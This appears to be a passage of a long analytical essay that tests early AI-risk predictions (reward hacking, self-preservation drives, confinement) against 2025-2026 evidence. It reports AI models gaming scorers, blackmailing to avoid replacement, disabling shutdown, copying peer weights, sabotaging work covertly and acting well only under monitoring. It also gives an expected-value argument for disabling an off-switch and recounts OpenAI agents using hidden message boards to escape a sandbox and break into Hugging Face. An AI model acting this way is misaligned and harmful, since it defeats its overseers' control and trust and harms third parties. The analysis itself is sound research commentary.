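Cheating is much rarer when a task is solvable and offers no planted shortcut. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a judge found reward hacking in 17 of 2,300 successful attempts at agent tasks. METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on its broad set of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a set of research tasks, perhaps because the model could read the entire scoring function in those tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Gui removed every copy of the answer from the test environment. Nearly every model still searched for it, in the project's history and elsewhere on the disk, mostly on the hardest problems.

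Models also rank differently on different benchmarks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a shortcut rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and the highest rate, 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *BAITBENCH*, the next version of Claude Opus, 4.6, had the highest rate, 76.1%. A model that never edits a test may still exploit a flaw in the data, so a low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence that the model avoids other kinds of shortcut.

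*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides the best evidence on causes. It introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model has to summarize several articles, but one task file is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

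They then compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, a stage of training that rewards answers which pass an automatic check. In every pair, the later model exploited its instructions more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits the explanation, since the training tasks included a lot of code. No reward depends on the score in these experiments. As METR also argues, the models appear to have learned in training that pursuing the score earns reward, and to have kept doing it afterward. Gui likewise calls this a "learned shortcut".

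This is closer to Hibbard's machine, which manufactures smiles, than to a paperclip maker whose goal somebody typed in. Developers train language models partly on the approval of human raters. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, as a form of the same failure, and a flattering chatbot is a mild version of Hibbard's machine.

### Barnett's challenge

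By 2023, GPT-4 could give a sensible answer when asked whether covering the galaxy with smileys would make people happy. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) should therefore consider alignment easier than they once did.

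Barnett's criticism concerned "value identification", the task of producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. He did not accuse them of believing that AI would never understand human values. An AI's understanding of human values is not enough to provide such a function, because the AI might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 comes close to providing one, because people can describe outcomes to it and read its judgements. Barnett quoted MIRI's Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares also called the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI.

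Yudkowsky's side replied that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values. Soares had written that most of the problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", not choosing what to point it at. Other defenders added that experience corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its preferences, so an AI can learn what people value without adopting those values. In 2010 Yudkowsky had applauded the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language this well before it could match people at science.

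Barnett answered that Bensinger's own essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", warns of an AI that follows its assigned function too exactly. If so, a better function would have solved a large part of the problem.

The old texts partly support both sides. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem of making AI friendly as "one of communication", which is hard to reconcile with the view that communication was never the difficulty. Barnett is right that communication has turned out easier than the essay suggests. But Yudkowsky had already separated what an AI knows from what its code makes it pursue in a 2006 e-mail, so the defence predates GPT-4.

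Barnett also suggested that people could soon use a model's judgement as an adequate "human value function". This might fail for the same reason as the bottle count. A model that agrees with people about ordinary outcomes is still a proxy for their judgement, and a system trained hard against it will find the cases where it disagrees with them. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards whatever cheating the monitor misses, and reports that OpenAI has seen models respond to such training by cheating in ways that are harder to detect. Nobody knows how hard a system can be trained against a language model's judgement before that judgement stops being a reliable guide to what people want.

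### Verdicts

The early texts predicted that a machine could not learn the limits of ordinary human concepts from examples, but language models have learned them well enough to recognize their own cheating. Misunderstandings still cause harm repeatedly, as in the wrong-goal cases that Zhong and colleagues collected. Good behaviour can also result from a misunderstanding. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that models scored well on a test of whether they accept interruption because they had misunderstood the test. These mistakes look like lapses by software that usually gets such things right.

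AI systems have caused harm by pursuing the wrong target, partly as predicted. Most of the evidence comes from tests, but Ozer and Nti recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for ways to raise an evaluation score broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The central part of the prediction came true, because software pursued the score without being asked to, even though it could often distinguish the score from its purpose. But today's models differ from Bostrom's imagined machine, which pursues one goal everywhere and resists correction. They cheat on one task, work honestly on the next, and sometimes stop cheating after a single clear sentence of instruction.

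## Machines that protect themselves and gather resources

Bostrom's paperclip maker resists anyone who tries to change its goal, although nobody designed it to. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made the best-known argument that machines in general would do the same. In "The Basic AI Drives", a paper he presented in March 2008, he argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would protect itself and gather resources, whatever its makers wanted it for. His example was a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation, he warned that unless its designers took great care, the robot would resist anyone trying to unplug it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

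HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had behaved in much this way forty years earlier. HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. After it reports a fault that nobody can find, two astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips through the window, then kills one of them and three colleagues in hibernation. It tells the survivor that the mission is too important to let him put it at risk. The film leaves open whether HAL is broken, frightened or simply following its orders, whereas Omohundro's robot would resist being switched off even without a fault or fear.

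### Why a chess robot would mind the switch

The argument has six steps:

1. An intelligent system has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. Omohundro did not care what the goal was or how engineers had built the system, and he explicitly included neural networks.
2. If the system can improve its own software, it will, because a better algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards. It will treat any barrier to this as one more problem to solve.
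3. Self-improvement makes its preferences consistent. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and a system that inspects itself will remove such flaws. A theorem in economics then implies that it acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number.
4. It will guard that utility function. If an arsonist gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, its future self would work against everything it now values.
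5. It will protect itself, because a robot that is off plays no chess.
6. It will gather space, time, energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal. Unless someone builds in a concern for others, it has no reason to care whom it hurts.

Omohundro allowed for some odd exceptions to the fourth step. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and reveal this to its rivals so that they leave it alone. He also saw that a robot whose goal was to increase its internal count of chess games won could change the count without playing chess, a problem now called reward hacking.

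*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument on Omohundro's website, adds a reason for a system to copy itself. If copies run in many places, losing one matters less. The original still tries to survive, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of its copies' commitment.

The claims about self-improvement are meant to show that nearly all systems would come to pursue a goal consistently, however messy they were at the start. These claims are weak when applied to an agent that cannot rewrite its own weights. A short calculation shows that self-protection requires much weaker assumptions.

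Suppose an agent cares only about finishing one task, worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If it keeps running, it finishes with probability p = 0.9. There is a probability q = 0.2 that its operator will switch it off first. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected value is

(1 − q)p = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Now suppose it can disable the switch, but the time this takes lowers its chance of finishing by c = 0.01. Its expected value becomes

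p − c = 0.89

An agent that picks the higher number disables the switch, as it would whenever c is less than qp, which is 0.18 here. The calculation includes no wish to survive. Once the agent has finished its task, it has no reason to disable the switch.

Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this logic and explain it to friends, while adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it. The logic is simple, but it depends on assumptions that may not hold. The table changes one assumption at a time.

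| Situation | Expected value of leaving the switch alone | Expected value of disabling it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| After a shutdown, another copy would finish the task just as reliably | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| The operator catches one attempt in four and then shuts the agent down | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| The agent counts disobeying its operator as a loss of 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

To resist shutdown, the agent therefore has to expect that being shut down would leave its task undone, know a way to prevent the shutdown that will probably work, and have no other goal that outweighs the gain. It also has to choose actions by their consequences. A planner like the softbot's is designed to do so, but a language model may or may not. Omohundro's remedy of building human values into the machine corresponds to the last row.

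*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that the chess example is impossible by definition, because a chess program searches only among chess moves and its goal has no meaning outside that search. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which have become far better than any human player without trying to protect their power supply. The objection doesn't apply to an agent with a command line, because editing a shutdown script is one of the actions it can choose.

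### The Riemann hypothesis, with and without the Earth

A vivid example of the resource drive is usually attributed to Marvin Minsky. Someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the machine takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. The attribution is second-hand, and Minsky disputed a quotation that *Life* had attributed to him, so the exact wording may not be reliable.

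The Riemann Hypothesis now has a proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nobody has reported that Claude tried to take over any computers while working on it. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct on November 21 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

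This refutes the simplest reading of the example, that a machine able to prove the hypothesis becomes dangerous as soon as someone asks for the proof. It is also evidence against Omohundro's "almost every", since Claude is a powerful system by any standard he could have had in mind in 2008.

It is much weaker evidence about the machine in the story, which cares only about the proof and has a practical way to seize computers. For such a machine, extra hardware is worth whatever it adds to the chance of success. If the machine expects to succeed with probability 0.95, and the rest of the planet would raise this to 0.99, then seizing the planet is worthwhile as long as the attempt itself lowers the chance of success by less than 0.04. Claude, unlike that machine, was not left alone with the problem. Alpöge, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*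 (2026), describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Researchers have tested self-protection more directly. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4, then its flagship model, access to the internal e-mail of a fictional company. The model learned from the messages that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). In most runs it threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan.

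Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a harsher scenario, the models could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. Most did so when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans.

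The researchers had left the models few alternatives. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* reports that the messages discouraged the models from discussing the threat with human co-workers. Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced "binary choices between failure and harm" and called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". One of its alignment researchers later said that the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

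The rates therefore can't be used to predict what office software will do. An artificial test can still reveal a mechanism, though, and any test of whether a model will do harm to avoid being shut down has to include a harmful way to avoid it.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that the earlier results came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without that language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. Businesses almost never include such language in their prompts.

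That is reassuring in practice, but it fits Omohundro's explanation rather well. In the calculation above, the agent values staying on only because of the task. With the 0.30 penalty for disobedience, it leaves the switch alone until the task is worth about 1.8 times as much, and then disables it. An independent survival instinct should depend much less on how strongly a prompt emphasizes the task. But the result also fits a model that treats emphatic language as a cue for drama.

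### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, found that AI models sometimes protect other models from shutdown without being told to, a behavior Omohundro had not predicted. Each model had to grade another model or manage its files, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. All eight models tested protected the other model at least some of the time, by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying its weights to another server or behaving well only when they expected monitoring.

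According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled shutdown in 99.7% of trials involving a model it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing the task and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. The models also protected models they had recorded as uncooperative, though less often. The prompts did not include the goal-stressing language that Google DeepMind had blamed for the earlier results.

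The assigned task in these tests was to grade honestly or follow the file rules, so protecting the other model meant failing the task. An instrumental drive should help a system complete its task. The self-protection results also fit poorly with Omohundro's argument. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of trials when alone but in 31% when another model was present. The presence of another model should not affect a system that stays on only to finish its work.

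Models also differ more than a universal drive would suggest. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a fictional job at an AI lab, helping to train away another model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged this work in 11 of 20 runs, in one case by replacing the crucial data with zeros and reporting a normal run. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined, although many of them interfered openly. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked most often that it might be in a test, in 12 of its 20 runs, so its behaviour elsewhere is hard to predict from these results. The scenario came from a deliberate search for failures, and 20 runs per model are too few to rank the models.

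### Two incidents outside the laboratory

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, recognized the work as AI-generated and closed the proposal. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him as prejudiced.

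The agent ran on OpenClaw, the open-source program behind the deleted e-mails at Meta. Its operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the operator had set up the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent stayed online for six days after the attack.

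Shambaugh's own posts are more reliable than the press coverage. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he points out that Ars Technica published quotes from him that he never wrote. The magazine admitted that an AI tool had invented them.

Lynch and colleagues interpret the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. If so, the agent harmed someone who was blocking its goal, with the indifference to others that Omohundro warned about. But nobody had threatened to switch the agent off, and merged code is not a resource. The evidence about its instructions comes from an anonymous operator who has an interest in how the incident is perceived.

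The other incident involved gathering resources. *Let It Flow* (2025), by the Chinese developers of an agent model called ROME, describes it first-hand. They trained ROME by reinforcement learning, letting it run commands in sandboxes and rewarding it for completing tasks. During training, the agent diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency without being prompted to. The developers found out through security alerts.

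ROME's mining only loosely resembles Omohundro's robot raising funds for chess lessons. Money helps with almost any goal, but mining would have served ROME's tasks only if ROME could spend the proceeds on them, and nobody has shown that it could or that it tried. Reinforcement learning makes a model try many sequences of commands, and mining scripts are common on hacked servers and in writing about them, so the agent may simply have reproduced one. The credentials that OpenAI's agents gathered in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may be a better example of acquiring resources for a task.

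Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched 180,000 transcripts and found 698 cases in which an AI system acted against its user's intentions or did something deceptive or covert. That category is much broader than self-protection and would include many of the deletions and instances of test-rigging that other researchers have documented.

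### Are the models acting out stories?

It is harder to credit Omohundro with predicting the blackmail results because the text used to train language models mentions HAL many times. A model might resist shutdown by imitating the computer in such stories, rather than by reasoning that staying on would help with its task. *Are misaligned LLMs acting out sci-fi stories?* sets out this hypothesis and proposes a test, but reports no results.

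In a controlled experiment for *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, then 50 billion more of higher quality, varying only the content about AI. They asked each model thousands of questions about what an AI assistant would do, each with one good and one bad option. The bad option always had some appeal as a means to other goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Some questions came from the same articles as the documents the researchers added, while others came from textbooks and had no matching added documents.

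| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI that a model is trained on clearly affects how it predicts an AI will behave. The evidence against science fiction in particular is weaker, because the filter removed factual writing about AI along with the novels, and the added documents included imitation research papers and news reports as well as stories. Training mixes containing only uplifting stories did poorly. Extra documents about bad AI made no difference on the textbook questions, and after a further round of chat training, the model trained on them made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The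 models were also too small to work as agents, so these results cover only their answers to written questions.

OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. Its paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, reports that the documents still shifted answers to the same kind of question, but by less. After the model was trained in reasoning, the effect mostly disappeared in chat tests and was undetectable on average in agent tests. On a version of the blackmail scenario, the model trained on documents about good AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about bad AI, but both behaved better than a model trained on neither. The researchers suggest that thinking about alignment at all may matter more than whether the stories end well or badly.

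This fits the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which argued in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that later training shapes a model far more than the text it first learns from. The group also expects training on hard problems to produce a drive for success and power by itself. This is close to Omohundro's prediction, except that the drive comes from reward rather than planning. OpenAI's results support only the claim about later training, because its tests did not show such a drive emerging.

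Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail because it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what its pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of chat without tools, so acting as an agent with an e-mail account was unfamiliar. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

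Anthropic then trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of them specifically about blackmail, and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Ars Technica covered the work under the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

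The experiments support a weaker claim than the headline, because good stories can improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories did not cause it. Kutasov and colleagues got an even larger improvement from a small set of chats in which the model advises people on their own ethical dilemmas, with no heroic AI in them. They did not run the direct test, which would be to remove the stories about evil AI from Claude's pretraining and repeat the blackmail scenario. But the effect of the name is hard to explain if the model was only calculating how to complete its task, since changing the name would not change that calculation.

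All this makes the tests weaker evidence for Omohundro's prediction. Scoring a forecast normally assumes that it did not influence the outcome, but these models learned from text that includes the novels and essays, probably Omohundro's among them. Similarly, a newspaper's prediction of a bank run may cause the run even if the bank was sound. A model that is only imitating HAL can still ruin someone if it has access to a real e-mail account. Training on better stories might change the behavior of an imitator, but it would do less for a system that has worked out for itself that it cannot finish its task if it is switched off.

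A cleaner test would keep the drama of the blackmail scenario and change only whether the shutdown threatens the task, for instance by promising that an equally capable copy will finish it. An agent of Omohundro's kind would then not resist the shutdown, as in the second row of the first table, while an imitator probably still would. Google DeepMind's experiment comes close to this, but it varies how strongly the prompt stresses the goal, which also changes the prompt's tone.

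### Verdicts

Self-protection gets the verdict "seen only in tests". It arose partly in the way that was predicted, though this is a close call. The behaviour almost disappeared without prompts that stressed the goal, which suggests that the value of the task was driving it, but the effect of Claude's name suggests that imitation contributed. Models' protection of other models arose in a different way from the one predicted, since it worked against the task they had.

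At least one AI agent has gathered resources. ROME mined cryptocurrency unprompted, at its developers' expense. Under the strict rule, this counts as having come by another route, because nobody has established that the agent did it in order to do its tasks better. The attack on Shambaugh did real harm but was neither self-protection nor resource gathering. A seizure of resources on the scale of Minsky's example is "not seen".

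## Confined AI that gets out

A common answer to worries about powerful machines was to confine them to a sealed computer. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, argued that people could surround a superhuman machine with rules or physical barriers, examine its results and use them safely. But Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

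Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house with only a limited data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, a master who spends one minute reading a message gives the prisoner a million minutes, or nearly two years, to work on the next one. The prisoner's only advantage over the masters is speed, and Vinge expected a strongly superhuman mind to differ from ours by far more than that.

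He also considered building rules into the machine's mind, as Asimov had done with his robots. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous kind. He made this argument about rules, but it applies equally well to confining a machine.

### The AI-box experiments

Many people could not imagine any argument that would make them release a dangerous AI, since they could just say no. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test this. He played the AI, and the doubter played a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. They typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not release the AI, Yudkowsky paid a small sum.

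The first two games had no fixed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, and he wrote the rest down afterwards. The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can resist by any means, including plain stubbornness. The release must be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count. The AI player decides the result of any imaginary test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has supplied one, and the gatekeeper cannot reply that it killed all the patients. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

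Nathan Russell let the AI out in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean let it out that July with $20 at stake. Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the second game lasted about four hours. He later played three more games for much larger sums, and stopped after winning the first and losing the other two.

Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Nobody outside the games can check what persuaded the gatekeepers. Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the same mailing list, asked how committed they had been and suggested that outsiders question them in public beforehand. The setting was also artificial, because a real laboratory could require several people to agree to a release. The three wins show that some people who felt sure they would refuse gave in, but they are weak evidence of how often a real gatekeeper would. Experiments on how well language models persuade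 people have since provided better evidence.

The rules also excluded some easier ways out. Yudkowsky noted that a real AI could obviously escape if the gatekeeper gave it "input-only" internet access, which lets it request web pages but not post anything. Each request sends text to whoever runs the site, so the AI could still send messages. He mentioned a night janitor with a cellphone as another weak point. Neither counted as a win, because the game was meant to test whether words alone could change a gatekeeper's mind.

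### Companies connected the models themselves

People gave language models internet access without the models having to persuade them. In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could send search queries and follow links, which is close to the input-only access in Yudkowsky's rules. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web and use other companies' services. Within weeks, hobbyists were running GPT-4 in a loop with programs such as Auto-GPT. In October 2024 Anthropic gave developers a version of Claude that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser. By early 2026 people were giving OpenClaw agents access to their e-mail.

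Vinge's point about competition explains this better than his example of the prisoner. A model that can look things up and place orders is more useful, and customers pay more for it. The AI-box game didn't cover the case where the gatekeeper lets the AI out before they start talking.

Developers still used sandboxes for training and testing, but these had openings too. OpenAI gave its test machines a command line and tools for browsing the web and installing software, and controlled their network access separately. Some tasks allowed limited web access, while others were supposed to run without any.

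### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI (2026) had switched off safeguards that normally stop them from dangerous hacking. The agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with agents working on other tasks.

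They had found ways to do both during training in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent that lacked a file left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents then began using the service as a message board too.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note, asking for a missing file |
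| May 26 | Agents get onto the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity knocks out the package service; OpenAI repairs it and, in doing so, clears the board |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents rebuild the board, using folder names as messages, and regain internet access |
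| July 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shares them |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible |

The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in software on OpenAI's network. They then broke into Hugging Face using flaws in its systems and credentials that other people had left exposed online.

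METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts from July 7 to 13 and counted around 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents sent 70,000 messages, and 700 agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model now on sale, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

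Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 agent actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, pointed out that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

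### Cheating on a test they had already beaten

The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may have no solution. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agent that restarted the board on July 8 had concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately.

METR and Redwood analysed why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and found that the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials that the group could use. OpenAI had first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. The transcripts show that within four hours of the first message on the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published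 paper on ExploitGym and thought the scoring program might also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the following days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the flag, so the agents that already had their flags were attacking another company to get past a check that did not exist.

This is a much more extreme form of reward hacking than editing a test file. It also fits poorly with Omohundro's self-protecting robot, because the agents recruited "sacrificial" members of the group to end their own runs so that the others could see how the scorer responded.

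### The agents that hesitated

In July, Fortune suggested that the models may not have seen their actions as cheating. The reasoning OpenAI published in August rules this out for some of them. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution."

Another agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and carried on, although no person had approved any of this.

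Some agents refused. One read the board, called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. When an agent proposed e-mailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited objections, another told it not to send the e-mail. A few took destructive steps to stop the group from transferring private data. These refusals show that the models could recognize the limits of their task, but they did not stop the attack, because the remaining agents could continue without the ones that left.

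### What the agents took, and who noticed

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets its customers download, and that its software packages were clean. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

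Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security signals. It then tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they did not distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers.

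OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to the agents, which were by then breaking into more of its network.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. A team inside the company saw an agent using the message board in late May. The staff who answered the June 27 alert also found the board, but the managers handling the outage a week later did not know about it. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had such monitors at the time but was not running them on these tests. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that checking agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring"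 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*).

### Was it really an escape?

ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, as saying that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money. Others argued that the outcome was unsurprising because people had switched off some of the safeguards.

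The second objection is partly right. When OpenAI later gave the models the instructions and software they normally have in ChatGPT, it found that their tendency to attack infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI had left the sandbox in place, and the agents broke out of it. Publicity can't explain the incident either, since Hugging Face found and announced the intrusion before anyone knew whose models were responsible.

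METR and Redwood took no payment for their investigation, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts and chose the week they covered. The investigators did not assess the extent of the security breach or OpenAI's safeguards. The evidence on the agents' motives is therefore stronger than the evidence that OpenAI has found everything the agents did.

### Australia, the pauses and a bill in Congress

In June, the same summer as the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026).

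After the July incident, OpenAI shut down the research model. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, because another research model had gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, states that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access. After five years of connecting its products to the web, OpenAI now keeps the models it is still building in something like Drexler's sealed machine.

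Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the break-in as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report serious incidents only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The July incident began in a structured test, so a developer could argue that it would not have had to report it.

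### Prediction and event compared

Vinge and Yudkowsky both expected a confined AI to get out by influencing the people guarding it, either by giving them useful advice or by changing their minds. OpenAI's agents instead bypassed the people overseeing them. METR and Redwood searched the transcripts for attempts to deceive people and found few. One of the worst was a malicious code change with a misleading description. The staff who let the test continue in June had misjudged what they were seeing, but no agent had tried to persuade them. The closest parallel to the AI-box game was an exchange between two agents in which one hesitated and the other told it to go ahead.

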